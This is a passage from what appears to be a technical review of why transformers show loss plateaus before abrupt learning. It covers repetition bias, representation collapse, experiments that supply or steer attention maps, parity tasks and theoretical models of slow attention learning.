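### Partial solutions on other tasks

Gopalani and Hu repeated their experiment on six more tasks:

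| Task | Correct output | Typical output during the plateau |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix sum | Running total of the inputs, modulo 17 | Only the first output is reliably correct |
| Permutation | The inputs, in an order given by a second list | The right tokens in the wrong order |
| Addition of numbers with up to four digits | The digits of the sum, last digit first | The final carry, 0 or 1, is correct |
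| Histogram | For each input, how often it occurs in the sequence | One token, repeated almost throughout |
| Reverse | The inputs in reverse order | Repeated tokens |
| Copy | The inputs in the same order | Repeated tokens |

The term "partial solution" fits some tasks better than others. In the permutation task, the model has clearly solved half of the problem. In the histogram task, Gopalani and Hu count the repetition itself as the partial solution. This makes some sense because the inputs are 16 random numbers from 1 to 12, so a constant answer of 2 would be right about 37% of the time. They do not describe a partial solution for the reverse and copy tasks because the plateau is so brief.

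Outputs can also understate what a model has learned. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) used probes, which try to read a particular quantity from a network's internal vectors. On tasks including addition and multiplication, models learned useful intermediate quantities for early positions while the loss was stagnant or falling slowly. Many of these "quiet features" disappeared after the drop. The models may have switched to other representations, but the paper does not investigate this. A feature that appears during the plateau may therefore not be part of the final solution.

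### Repetition bias and representation collapse

On the moving-window sum, the model soon begins to output sequences such as 7, 7, 7, 7. This repetition bias is a property of the outputs, unlike data repetition, the recurrence of tokens or examples in the training data. Gopalani and Hu measure it as the share of neighbouring outputs that are equal:

$$\rho = \frac{\text{number of positions } i < n \text{ with } y_{i+1} = y_i}{n-1}.$$

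The 16 outputs form 15 neighbouring pairs, and $\rho$ is the fraction of these pairs whose two outputs are equal. It is small at initialization but rises to about 0.8, or about 12 of the 15 pairs, within about 50 steps. Correct outputs would give a $\rho$ of only about 0.06, because two neighbouring sums share one input and are equal only if their other inputs match.

The third sign, representation collapse, concerns the vectors $h_i$ from which the last layer computes its predictions. Gopalani and Hu compare the directions of these vectors at two output positions by their cosine similarity:

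$$\text{COS}_{i,j} = \frac{h_i \cdot h_j}{\|h_i\|\,\|h_j\|}.$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Early in training, its average over all output positions except the first rises to about 0.95, which corresponds to an angle of roughly 18 degrees. The first position is an exception because the model already predicts that output correctly.

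Collapse and repetition are closely connected because the model processes the vector at every position in the same way. It normalizes the vector, which removes differences in length, and the final layer then turns it into scores for the possible tokens. If the vectors point in nearly the same direction, their scores are nearly the same, and the most probable token is usually the same too.

The collapse arises in the attention layer. The vectors at different positions are still distinct just before that layer, but just after it they are much longer and their cosine similarity approaches 1. This would happen if attention added nearly the same large vector at every position, making the differences between positions relatively small. Both the similarity and the length begin to fall during the plateau, while the loss is still barely changing.

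In this small model, neither sign is present at initialization, so training must produce them. Deeper transformers can be partly collapsed from the start. In *Transformers Are Born Biased*, Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) fed sequences of random tokens to untrained models. One model with 24 layers and 1.2 billion weights predicted the same token, out of about 50,000, for 10.2% of the sequences. Another random initialization favoured a different token. The effect was far weaker in a small LLaMA-type model, which predicted no token for more than 0.09% of the sequences. Li, Tong and colleagues trace the preference to MLPs and attention layers that push the vectors towards a shared direction. Their numbers can't be compared directly with Gopalani and Hu's, because they compare the last positions of different sequences, whereas Gopalani and Hu compare positions within one sequence.

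### Tests of where the repetition comes from

Repetition bias might come from the training data. If the correct answers contain a few repeats, the model could pick up that pattern and exaggerate it. Gopalani and Hu tested this idea with prefix sums. No input is 0, so no running total repeats the one before it.

On this task, $\rho$ never rose much, but the model still used only a few distinct tokens. To capture this form of repetition, Gopalani and Hu calculate the entropy of each output sequence:

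$$H = \sum_v p_v \ln \frac{1}{p_v},$$

where $p_v$ is the share of outputs equal to token $v$. A sequence of 16 outputs that switches back and forth between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69, compared with 2.77 for 16 different tokens. Early in training, the entropy of the model's outputs fell well below that of the correct answers, and the cosine similarity rose to about 0.8.

The bias therefore does not depend on neighbouring values in the data being equal. Repeats further apart may still contribute, since the same running total usually occurs more than once in a sequence of 16.

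Gopalani and Hu also tried the opposite extreme, a task in which all 16 correct outputs equal the first input. The loss had no noticeable plateau, although accuracy paused briefly. One training step raised the average cosine similarity to about 0.5. The model soon repeated its first output at more than 90% of positions, even when that output was wrong. Two variants, whose answers consist of two or four blocks of repeated tokens, also had no loss plateau.

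Gopalani and Hu conclude that transformers learn repetitive sequences more easily, and that this likely causes the bias. The experiment supports the first claim well but is weaker evidence for the second, because the model had to repeat tokens to solve this task. They leave open why early training leads to such a degenerate state.

Repetition may occur partly because a model that cannot yet find the relevant inputs has no basis for predicting different tokens at different positions. Gopalani and Hu always take the most probable token as the output, so even a tiny preference for one token can appear as complete repetition. In the moving-window sum, 0 is the correct answer for 6.3% of the sums and each other number for 5.9%, so a model that had learned only these frequencies would output 0 for every sum.

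### Early checkpoints of language models

Language models also go through a repetitive phase, in which the role of token frequencies is easier to see. Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, trained five models of 124 million parameters each on English web text. After 100 steps, 99.8% of the tokens the models generated were "the", a comma or a period. By step 1,000, 86.5% of the completions contained the phrase "of the first". Chang and colleagues connect this repetition to the order in which the models learn, with predictions first resembling the frequencies of single tokens, then of pairs, and later of longer phrases.

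Guan and Huang (2023), in *Mitigating the Learning Bias towards Repetition by Self-Contrastive Training for Open-Ended Generation*, interpret a similar observation as a bias towards copying. They trained GPT-2 from scratch on 1,000 text sequences. Early in training, its top prediction was a token that had already occurred in the text at about 90% of positions. But a model that always predicted "the" would also score highly on this measure, so the result doesn't distinguish copying from a preference for frequent tokens. Guan and Huang suggest that the bias may come from the architecture, the loss or the way models generate text token by token.

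Gopalani and Hu tested whether representation collapse also occurs in language models by examining published checkpoints (saved training states) of two open model families, Pythia and OLMo-2. They had the models generate eight tokens in response to each of 100 school science questions, then compared the last-layer vectors for those tokens.

| Model | Point in training | Average cosine similarity |
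|---|---|---|
| Pythia, four sizes from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters | Initialization | 0.4–0.65 |
| Pythia, the same four sizes | After a few steps | Above 0.9 |
| OLMo-2, 7 billion parameters | Step 150, the earliest checkpoint | About 0.93 |
| OLMo-2, 7 billion parameters | Step 600 | About 0.43 |

Many of Pythia's early answers were a single repeated token, such as a line break. The similarities were about the same when the models sampled tokens at random instead of always taking the most probable one, so the collapse is not caused by that way of choosing tokens.

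Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, found an early collapse in the same two families with a different measure. They estimated how many dimensions the last-position vectors of many texts effectively occupy. This number fell rapidly while the learning rate was still ramping up, then grew two- to threefold. At step 1,000, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model still produced repetitive text unrelated to the prompt. Gopalani and Hu found that the model's cosine similarity had already fallen to 0.43 by step 600. Repetitive text can apparently continue after the collapse ends, although the two studies used different prompts.

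### Does repetition cause the plateau?

The evidence that repetition and collapse help cause the plateau comes mainly from their timing and from comparisons between tasks. Both are strongest early in the plateau and fade as the model approaches the drop. They are milder on the reverse task than on the moving-window sum, and mildest on the copy task, and the plateaus get shorter in the same order. There is no plateau when the correct answer is itself repetitive.

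Other results suggest that repetition accompanies the plateau but does not cause it. In the permutation task, the repetition fades by about step 100, and the model only then begins to output the right tokens in the wrong order. Something else must keep the loss high during that later part of the plateau. In language models, repetition and collapse appear while the overall loss is falling, so they do not by themselves stop learning. The matrix-completion model had a long plateau while it correctly copied a varied set of visible entries.

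The second reading is more convincing. A model that does not yet bring the right information to each position will make similar predictions at many positions and be unable to lower the loss much further, so both problems would have the same cause. Gopalani and Hu's interventions on the attention map fit this account, because they change the length of the plateau together with the amount of repetition and collapse. But they do not isolate the effect of repetition, which would require suppressing repetition without changing attention.

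## Experiments on attention as the cause of the plateau

To test whether slow learning of the attention map causes the plateau, researchers have tracked the map during training and also changed it directly.

### How attention develops while the loss is flat

Gopalani and Hu write $\Omega$ for the position pairs that matter in the moving-window sum, which link the first output to one input and each later output to two. They define an attention progress measure:

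$$\text{APM} = \frac{\sum_{(i,j)\in\Omega} |A_{ij}|}{\sum_{(i,j)} |A_{ij}|}.$$

It gives the share of all attention that falls on the pairs in $\Omega$. It uses absolute values because attention weights can be negative without a softmax. A model that spread its attention evenly over the 18 to 32 positions available to a later output would put 6–11% on the two that matter.

The measure rises from near 0 to about 0.8 over the run, more gradually than the loss falls. It increases noticeably during the plateau, before the pattern is visible. This shows only that attention improves before the loss drops, so Gopalani and Hu also intervened on attention.

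### Changing the attention map during training

One set of experiments multiplied the attention weights in $\Omega$ by a constant $c$ from a chosen training step onwards, for every output except the first. Another copied some of the weights from a finished run into a new model, froze them, and trained the rest from a random initialization.

| Intervention | Plateau | Repetition and collapse |
|---|---|---|
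| $c = 10$ from the start | Shorter | Less repetition; cosine similarity peaks briefly at about 0.6 instead of 0.95 |
| $c = 10$ from step 25, 50 or 75 | Shorter | Similarity drops at once, and repetition then falls |
| $c = 0.5$ or $0.2$ from the start | Longer | Both last longer |
| Trained attention and embeddings, frozen | None | Little of either |
| Trained MLP, frozen | Remains | Remain |
| Trained embeddings and output layer, frozen | Remains | Remain |

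The multiplication strengthens the signal from the right positions and enlarges the gradient that reaches those attention weights by the same factor. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the plateau comes from a weak signal or from slow learning of the map.

The frozen-weight experiment is easier to interpret. The embeddings, which turn tokens and positions into vectors, had to be frozen along with the attention weights because the attention map depends on both. But trained embeddings did not help without trained attention, so the improvement came from the attention weights. With the right map in place, the MLP and output layer learned the task much faster and without a plateau, so learning addition modulo 17 is evidently not the slow part.

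Supplying the query and key matrices, which determine the attention map, was enough. Supplying the value and output matrices too made learning slightly faster and lowered the peak cosine similarity from about 0.45 to 0.15, so those two matrices also contribute to the collapse.

The trained MLP's failure to help is weaker evidence. Its weights suit the vectors that a trained attention layer produces, and an untrained layer produces different ones. Even a useful MLP might therefore fail to help because its weights don't fit the input.

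### Linear maps and the number of relevant positions

Baherwani and colleagues designed two tasks in which they could vary the difficulty of the attention pattern. In the linear-map task, the model reads $S$ random bits and must output $S$ new ones:

$$x' = Ax \bmod 2.$$

Each row of the matrix $A$ contains exactly $s$ ones, which mark the input bits that determine one output bit. The output bit is their parity, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1 and 0 otherwise. For example, if a row marks positions 2, 5 and 11, and the bits there are 1, 1 and 0, the output bit is 0. The matrix stays the same throughout a training run, so it also describes the ideal attention map.

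With 16 bits and three relevant positions per output, a one-layer transformer learned in jumps separated by plateaus. Each jump corresponded to one row of $A$. In one jump, between steps 2,500 and 3,000, two heads went from attending almost uniformly to jointly covering the relevant positions for a single output. The order and timing of the jumps varied with the random starting weights.

The researchers then added a constant to the attention scores of the relevant positions before the softmax. Adding $c$ to a score multiplies its weight by $e^c$ before normalization, so this is the softmax counterpart of Gopalani and Hu's multiplication. The models learned the task smoothly and almost immediately. With eight relevant positions out of 16, ordinary training made almost no progress in 10,000 steps, while training with the added constant succeeded in under 1,000.

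Difficulty depended on both $S$ and $s$. With 8 input bits, the models could learn every level of sparsity. With 16, they had the most trouble when about half the positions mattered. With 32, they learned almost none of the cases within 10,000 steps except the two simplest, where each output depended on one bit or on all of them.

The number of possible patterns explains part of this. There are 560 ways to choose three positions out of 16 and 12,870 ways to choose eight, but only one way to choose all 16. However, there are only 496 ways to choose two positions out of 32, fewer than for three out of 16, which the models did learn, so a longer input seems to make the search harder in some other way.

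### Cellular automata and the length of the context

The second task keeps the attention pattern simple and varies the distance over which it applies. The task uses a cellular automaton, a row of cells that changes in steps. Each cell has one of four colours, and a lookup table determines its next colour from its current colour and those of its two neighbours. Each training sequence contains 16 successive rows produced with one of 256 tables. The model has to infer the table from the earlier rows. To predict each new cell, it also needs the colours of the same cell and its two neighbours in the previous row.

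Baherwani and colleagues trained four-layer models on rows of 4 to 256 cells. As the rows got longer, the loss curves changed from smooth to abrupt. The researchers counted the plateau as ending at the first step where the loss fell below 1.3, slightly better than the 1.39 expected from guessing among four colours. The plateau's length grew multiplicatively with row length, and with 512 cells the models made no progress in 10,000 steps. When they biased attention towards the correct window, the plateau lasted only about 100 steps at every row length.

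Changing the number of tables, the number of colours or the number of times the model had to apply a table mostly had no effect on the plateau, unless the change made the task too hard to learn at all. Adding rows to the sequence lengthened the plateau, but very short sequences were also difficult because they gave too little information about the table.

Every batch contained the same number of tokens, so longer rows meant fewer sequences per batch, which could by itself slow learning. But the biased models learned quickly even with the longest rows, so any such slowdown must occur mainly in the search for the attention pattern.

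### What supplying the map leaves unexplained

These interventions give the model part of the answer. In the linear-map task, the attention map is $A$ itself. A model given that map only has to learn to compute a parity, so it is unsurprising that the plateau disappears. The result for the moving-window sum is more informative, because that model still had to learn modular addition.

Each intervention identifies a bottleneck without explaining it. Gopalani and Hu leave open why the attention map develops slowly and how quickly it develops in relation to the task's complexity.

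A correct attention pattern does not always remove the plateau. When Singh and colleagues supplied the previous-token pattern for an induction circuit, the plateau stayed much the same because matching and copying still had to develop. Baherwani and colleagues note that their tasks use fixed positions, and that patterns that depend on the input's content, as in induction heads, may behave differently.

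### More heads, more layers and other architectures

If the search for an attention pattern is the bottleneck, the design of the attention layer should affect how fast the model learns. Baherwani and colleagues found that adding heads of a fixed size lowered the final loss on both tasks. They hypothesize that each head searches independently, so more heads give more chances of finding the pattern.

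They also divided a fixed total width of 128 among different numbers of heads. A model with 128 heads, each using vectors of length 1, still learned the linear map quickly. It learned cellular automata much more slowly than models with fewer, larger heads, probably because each head needed longer vectors to hold information about the lookup table.

*The emergence of sparse attention* (2025) reports the opposite effect on a different task, where adding heads lengthened the initial plateau more than adding layers did. The benefit of more heads therefore seems to depend on the task or the training set-up.

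Extra layers helped with cellular automata but not with linear maps. A one-layer model learned the linear map, while models with 8 or 12 layers did not learn it within 10,000 steps. A larger model is therefore not always better at finding an attention pattern.

Baherwani and colleagues also tested MLP-Mixer, which replaces attention with learned weights for mixing positions. These weights are the same for every input, which suits a task whose relevant positions never change. MLP-Mixer learned the linear map about ten times faster than the transformer. It did worse on cellular automata, probably because it had to learn the window separately at each position, whereas attention can apply one rule to all of them.

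Five other architectures, including Mamba and RWKV, did worse than the transformer on both tasks. With 32 input bits, all five and the transformer stayed on the initial plateau of the linear-map task, so replacing attention does not in itself remove a plateau.

### The order in which the layers learn

The interventions described so far supplied attention from outside the model. *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs* (Han and Ghoshdastidar, 2026) instead varied the order in which a model could learn its parts. In the main task, the model reads a string of symbols from an alphabet of 50 and must decide whether it contains a particular target symbol, which the model has to discover from examples.

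They used a very small transformer with one attention weight and one output weight per symbol. In ordinary training, the output weight for the target pulled ahead of the others before attention to the target began to grow. The researchers then trained the two sets of weights separately, in different orders. This table gives the test accuracy on three of their six tasks:

| Training order | Contains the target | Contains both of two targets | Next token from context |
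|---|---|---|---|
| Everything together | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Attention only | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.02 |
| Output only | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.16 |
| Attention, then output | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.26 |
| Output, then attention, then output | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |

The third task is the second half of an induction circuit, with the previous-token step already supplied. In the last two rows, each initial stage for the first and third tasks was a single gradient step. One small update to the output weights was enough to make the next attention update useful, while the reverse order failed. The three-stage order matched ordinary training on five of the six tasks.

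The exception was the task with two targets, where training attention alone worked about as well. That model had four heads with random output weights, and some of them may have favoured a target from the start.

Han and Ghoshdastidar conclude that attention receives no useful signal until the output weights carry some information about the task, and they suggest that this may help to explain abrupt learning. This does not necessarily conflict with Gopalani and Hu's finding that a trained MLP does not shorten the plateau. The output weights in Han and Ghoshdastidar's small model act directly on the attended symbols, whereas Gopalani and Hu's frozen MLP received its input through untrained value and output matrices.

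### The same intervention in a grokking experiment

Hidajat, Stoll and An (2026), in *Grokking as Structural Inference*, steered attention in a case of grokking. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, with inputs of five tokens: a start token, the first number, a plus sign, the second number and an equals sign. Only the two numbers matter, so the ideal attention weights $\alpha^*$ are one half for each number and zero elsewhere. The researchers added a penalty to the training loss for departures from this ideal:

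$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \beta \sum_j \alpha^*_j \ln\frac{\alpha^*_j}{\alpha_j}.$$

$L_{\text{CE}}$ is the cross-entropy, $\alpha_j$ is the model's attention to position $j$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The sum is zero for ideal attention and $\ln(0.5/0.2) \approx 0.92$ for attention spread evenly over the five tokens.

A stronger penalty made the model generalize sooner. The delay was roughly proportional to $1/\beta$, down to a minimum set by the early part of training. Without the penalty, test accuracy stayed near chance until attention had moved close to the ideal.

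Hidajat and colleagues also found that ideal attention was not sufficient for full generalization. The model generalized only partly if they left the size of the MLP's weights uncontrolled, and fully when they also held the weights at a suitable size. When they controlled the weights but forced attention onto the irrelevant tokens, accuracy stayed at chance because those tokens contain no information about the two numbers.

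Correcting attention can therefore shorten the delay in both abrupt learning and grokking, but attention learns late for different reasons in the two cases. In the grokking runs, the gradient reaching the attention weights fell by orders of magnitude once the model had memorized its training data, because little training loss remained. This cannot explain the plateau in abrupt learning, because the training loss is still high during that plateau.

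### Plateaus in networks without attention

Parity is also hard for networks without an attention layer. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) studies a task with a single output. The input is $n$ random bits, written as $+1$ or $-1$, and the correct answer is the product of $k$ of them. The network has to find which $k$ bits matter. Each output of the linear-map task is a problem of this kind.

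The experiments covered two-layer networks, single neurons with unusual activation functions, and small transformers, mostly trained on fresh data at every step. Almost all of these networks went through a long plateau and then improved sharply, so attention is not necessary for abrupt learning. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) describes earlier research on linear and two-layer networks in which training from small weights moves from one saddle point to the next, with a plateau at each.

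The network might plateau on parity because it is searching at random for the right combination of bits. A guess that uses all but one of the relevant bits is correct only half the time, no better than a guess that uses none of them, so accuracy doesn't improve until the network has found them all.

Barak and colleagues present several kinds of evidence against random search. A random search would sometimes succeed almost at once, but none of a million training runs did. The time to success also depended heavily on the starting weights and much less on which examples the network saw.

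Their alternative is that the gradient contains information that accuracy does not show. Consider a neuron that adds up five bits with equal weights and outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose the answer $y$ is the product of the first two bits, and training increases the average of $y$ times the neuron's output. The first update to weight $i$ is then proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,y\,x_i\,\mathbf{1}\{x_1+\dots+x_5 \ge 0\}\,\big] = \begin{cases} \;\;\,3/16 & \text{for the two relevant bits,} \\ -1/16 & \text{for the other three.} \end{cases}$$

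The relevant weights grow and the others shrink, although this neuron cannot compute the parity by itself. Barak and colleagues call such a difference in size a Fourier gap. This gap gets smaller as $n$ and $k$ increase, so harder problems need more data or more steps. Barak and colleagues also tracked the largest change in any weight since the start of training. This progress measure grew during the plateau and distinguished learning a parity from training on random labels.

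For one idealized network, which multiplies $k$ separate sums, they proved that the error rate is at least 49% for almost all of training. The gradient on each relevant weight is the product of the other relevant weights, as in the three-number model of the induction circuit.

Making the networks wider sped up learning only up to a point, which is evidence against the idea that they learn by running independent searches in parallel, at least in these networks. Some two-layer networks with a polynomial activation function had no plateau, so the task alone does not determine whether one occurs.

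These experiments suggest that plateaus are common when a network must find a particular combination of inputs before its loss can fall much. Attention does much of this selection in a transformer, which would explain why it is so often the bottleneck. Barak and colleagues also observed grokking on parity when they used small, fixed training sets and weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights.

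### Quiet features and what happens without them

Models develop more than attention patterns while the loss is flat. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* covers ten tasks: binary addition and multiplication, a nested majority vote, five graph problems, and two problems of choosing the best part of a list. The models saw each example at most once. On six tasks, the loss stagnated or fell slowly as training compute increased, then dropped rapidly.

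The intermediate quantities that probes detected before the drop included the carry in addition and, for breadth-first search, the queue of points still to visit. To test whether the models used these quiet features, the researchers removed them. A probe for a yes-or-no feature corresponds to a direction $w$ and an offset $b$ in the model's internal vectors. They replaced each vector $x$ with the nearest one from which the probe could read nothing:

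$$x^* = x - \frac{w^\top x + b}{\|w\|^2}\, w.$$

They compared the effect with that of removing a random direction. The table gives the difference in test accuracy, in percentage points. "First operand" is the next bit of the first number, which the model needs for its next output.

| Task | Carry removed | First operand removed |
|---|---|---|
| Addition, 16 bits | −41.2 | 0.0 |
| Addition, 32 bits | −50.4 | −92.7 |
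| Addition, 64 bits | −75.1 | −6.4 |
| Multiplication, 16 bits | −20.3 | −0.05 |

Removing the queue lowered performance on breadth-first search by 43.6 points. When the task was to find the stretch of a list with the largest sum, removing information about whether the previous number was negative lowered performance by 4.1 points.

Most of the features therefore matter, but the first operand had no effect on 16-bit addition and a very large effect on 32-bit addition. A probe can detect information that the model does not use or that it also stores elsewhere.

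The addition models had a loss close to zero before the ablations, so the ablations show what a successful model needs, but not whether learning a feature earlier would have shortened the plateau. The paper suggests that in these tasks no step helps much until the others are in place, as with the parts of the induction circuit.

This is compatible with an attention bottleneck. A model must use attention to fetch the next bit of the first number from the input to an output position, but it must also compute the carry from the bits it has fetched. The study did not manipulate attention, so it is unclear which of these steps delays the other.

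## Why attention patterns are learned slowly at first

On several tasks, the plateau disappears when researchers supply the right attention map. A model takes a long time to find that map by itself, and existing theories attribute this to attention that starts out spread over many tokens, to small starting weights, and to the softmax function.

### One relevant token among many

In *The emergence of sparse attention*, Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues derive a plateau from a very small model. Each input is a sequence of $T$ random vectors $x_1, \dots, x_T$, each with $d$ entries of variance $1/d$. The correct output is $W^* x_T$, where $W^*$ is a fixed matrix. The model therefore has to learn both which token matters and how to transform it.

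The model is a stripped-down attention layer:

$$y = W \sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t x_t, \qquad \alpha = \text{softmax}(a_1, \dots, a_T).$$

The scores $a_t$ are trainable numbers, one per position, so attention does not depend on the content of the tokens. They all start at zero, which gives every token $1/T$ of the attention. The matrix $W$ also starts at zero.

Under these conditions the irrelevant positions keep equal scores and $W$ stays proportional to $W^*$, so two numbers describe the whole model. One is $w$, the size of $W$ in the direction of $W^*$, which should end up at $\sqrt d$. The other is $\Delta a$, the lead of the last token's score over the rest. It determines the attention $\alpha$ to the last token:

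$$\alpha = \frac{1}{1 + (T-1)\,e^{-\Delta a}}.$$

Zucchet and colleagues study gradient flow, an idealized form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps that follows the average gradient over all possible data. For a squared-error loss, the two numbers change at these rates:

$$\dot w = \frac{1}{d}\left[\alpha\,(\sqrt d - \alpha w) - \frac{(1-\alpha)^2}{T-1}\,w\right],$$

$$\dot{\Delta a} = \frac{w}{d}\,\alpha(1-\alpha)\left[\sqrt d - \alpha w + \frac{1-\alpha}{T-1}\,w\right].$$

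The terms with $T-1$ in the denominator come from the irrelevant tokens.

At the start, $w = 0$, so the model outputs zero wherever it attends. Changing the attention therefore cannot affect the loss, and the second rate is zero. The first rate is positive but only $1/(\sqrt d\,T)$, because the relevant token makes up $1/T$ of the mixture that $W$ receives. As a result, $W$ learns slowly until attention improves, which cannot happen until $W$ has learned something.

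For large $d$ and $T$, the equations near the start simplify to

$$\begin{pmatrix} \dot w \\ \dot{\Delta a} \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} \lambda \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & \lambda \\ \lambda & 0 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} w \\ \Delta a \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{1}{\sqrt d\, T},$$

and their solution is $w = \sinh(\lambda t)$ and $\Delta a = \cosh(\lambda t) - 1$. Both eventually grow like $e^{\lambda t}$, with a time constant of $\sqrt d\,T$. Before that, $w$ is about $\lambda t$ and $\Delta a$ only about $(\lambda t)^2/2$. With $d = 64$ and $T = 512$, the time constant is 4,096. After 410 time units $w$ has reached 0.1, but $\Delta a$ is still 0.005, which raises the attention to the right token by half a percent of its tiny starting value.

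This model is trained by gradient flow on the average loss, so its training and test performance cannot differ. Its plateau is therefore a case of abrupt learning rather than grokking.

### The length of the plateau

The linearized solution also gives the time the loss needs to fall by a fraction $\varepsilon$ of its initial value:

$$t_\varepsilon \approx \frac{\sqrt d\,T}{2}\,\ln\!\big(\varepsilon \sqrt d\,T\big).$$

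Suppose that $d = 64$, $T = 512$ and $\varepsilon = 0.8$, so the plateau counts as over when the loss has fallen to a fifth of its initial value. The formula gives $2{,}048 \times \ln 3{,}277$, or about 16,600 time units. Doubling $T$ raises this to about 36,000, slightly more than double because of the logarithm. The full derivation has an extra factor of 2 inside the logarithm, which would raise the first figure to about 18,000.

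These figures are all too high, because the linear approximation fails well before the loss has fallen by 80%. When Zucchet and colleagues simulated the full equations, the length of the plateau followed $1.51\,d^{0.49}\,T^{0.99}$. This formula gives about 5,600 for the same example.

The linearized equations leave out the exponential in the softmax. While $\alpha$ is small it is close to $e^{\Delta a}/T$, so a better approximation is $\dot w = \lambda e^{\Delta a}$ and $\dot{\Delta a} = \lambda w e^{\Delta a}$. Dividing one by the other gives $\Delta a = w^2/2$. Both numbers then shoot up without limit at time

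$$t = \frac{1}{\lambda}\int_0^\infty e^{-w^2/2}\,dw = \sqrt{\pi/2}\;\sqrt d\,T \approx 1.25\,\sqrt d\,T,$$

or about 5,100 in the example. The growth is faster than exponential, which helps to explain why the drop is so steep. The logarithm also disappears, in keeping with simulated exponents so close to 1/2 and 1. The theory's main prediction, a plateau proportional to $\sqrt d\,T$, holds up better than its formula for the escape time.

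Some of the assumptions can be relaxed without much effect. Zucchet and colleagues repeated the simulation with ordinary random values in $W$, sequences of 256 tokens and stochastic gradient descent in batches of 32, and the reduced equations still matched the loss closely. The argument does require uniform attention at the start, but transformers usually begin with nearly uniform attention.

### The same task in standard transformers

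Standard transformers show a similar plateau on a harder version of the task, in which the position of the relevant token changes from sequence to sequence and an extra input number marks it. The plateau again gets longer with $T$ and $d$, but at different rates:

| Model and training method | Fitted length of plateau | Factor when $T$ doubles | Factor when $d$ doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy model, gradient flow | $d^{0.49}\,T^{0.99}$ | 1.99 | 1.40 |
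| One layer, one head, plain gradient descent | $d^{1.44}\,T^{1.07}$ | 2.10 | 2.71 |
| One layer, one head, Adam | $d^{1.31}\,T^{0.57}$ | 1.48 | 2.48 |
| Two layers, four heads, Adam | $d^{1.29}\,T^{0.80}$ | 1.74 | 2.45 |

Adam makes the plateau less sensitive to sequence length, and on the hardest versions of the task it was almost 100 times faster than plain gradient descent. A likely reason is that Adam divides each weight's step by the typical size of its recent gradients, so a weak gradient can still produce a sizeable step.

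The exponent of $T$ also depends on the task, and it fell to about 0.3 when the relevant token stayed in one position throughout training. The toy model therefore predicts which factors lengthen the plateau in a transformer, but not by how much.

Zucchet and colleagues also tested associative recall, where the model reads pairs of tokens, then sees the first token of one pair again and must predict its partner. This requires an induction circuit. The length of the plateau grew with the number of pairs to the power 2.25, so doubling the pairs made it nearly five times as long. They suggest that the exponent is high because two attention patterns have to develop together, and each takes longer to learn as the sequence grows. This is close to the quadratic growth that Muşat and colleagues proved for their simplified induction circuit.

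### Starting close to a saddle point

Small starting weights can cause a plateau even when the sequence is short. A network multiplies weights from successive layers, as in the three-number model of the induction circuit, so training starts near the saddle point where all of these weights are zero and takes a long time to leave it.

The delay depends on how many small factors the network multiplies. Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, work this out for feedforward networks with smooth activation functions and a single output. If the first $r$ layers start at a small scale $\varepsilon$ and the others at ordinary size, the time to escape is proportional to

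$$\frac{1}{\Gamma} \;\text{ for } r=1, \qquad \frac{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{\Gamma} \;\text{ for } r=2, \qquad \frac{1}{\Gamma\,\varepsilon^{\,r-2}} \;\text{ for } r\ge 3,$$

where $\Gamma$ measures how strongly the inputs correlate with the correct output. Reducing $\varepsilon$ from 0.01 to 0.001 makes the plateau about 1.5 times as long with two small layers, but ten times as long with three. The theory requires $\Gamma$ to be above zero. It does not cover parity, where no single bit correlates with the answer.

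Attention layers multiply weights in the same way. *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention* (Zhang, Singh et al., 2025) studies an attention layer without softmax on a regression task. Each sequence contains $N$ pairs $(x_n, y_n)$, where $y_n$ is the dot product of $x_n$ with a vector that changes with each sequence. The model must predict the corresponding value for another input $x_q$. Its prediction depends on the pairs only through the average $\beta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_n y_n x_n$.

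Theorists often merge the query and key matrices of each head $i$ into one matrix $U_i$, whereas real transformers keep them separate. In the simplest case of separate weights, each head has one key vector $k_i$ and one query vector $q_i$. The two versions predict

$$\hat y_q = \sum_i v_i\, \beta^\top U_i\, x_q \qquad \text{and} \qquad \hat y_q = \sum_i v_i\, (\beta^\top k_i)(q_i^\top x_q),$$

where $v_i$ is the head's value weight.

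The version with merged keys and queries has one unstable fixed point, at zero, and a set of equally good solutions. Its loss stays flat for a time proportional to the logarithm of one over the initial weight size, then drops once. If the keys and queries are separate and the inputs have $D$ dimensions, there are $2^D$ fixed points, and the loss falls in $D$ steps with plateaus between them.

In simulations with $D = 4$, the loss dropped four times. At each drop, another head aligned its key with a principal direction of the inputs, starting with the direction of greatest variance. After $m$ drops, the model performed regression using only the first $m$ directions, and the loss at each plateau matched the value Zhang and colleagues calculated. Softmax attention showed the same contrast between one drop and several. The analysis assumes small initial weights and gradient flow.

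A different optimizer can remove the stages. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) analyses linear attention on the same kind of task under an idealized form of Muon, an optimizer that makes the update to a weight matrix equally strong in all its principal directions. With this optimizer, all the heads learn at the same time. The loss function is the same, so the saddle points alone cannot explain the stages.

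The saddle-point theory and the toy model overlap, but they explain the delay differently. In the toy model, the gradient on $w$ is small but not zero at the start, so training does not begin exactly at a saddle point. The plateau is long because each sequence contains many irrelevant tokens. Making the random values in $W$ larger would not shorten it much, because a random matrix has almost no component in the direction of $W^*$.

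### Heads that start out alike

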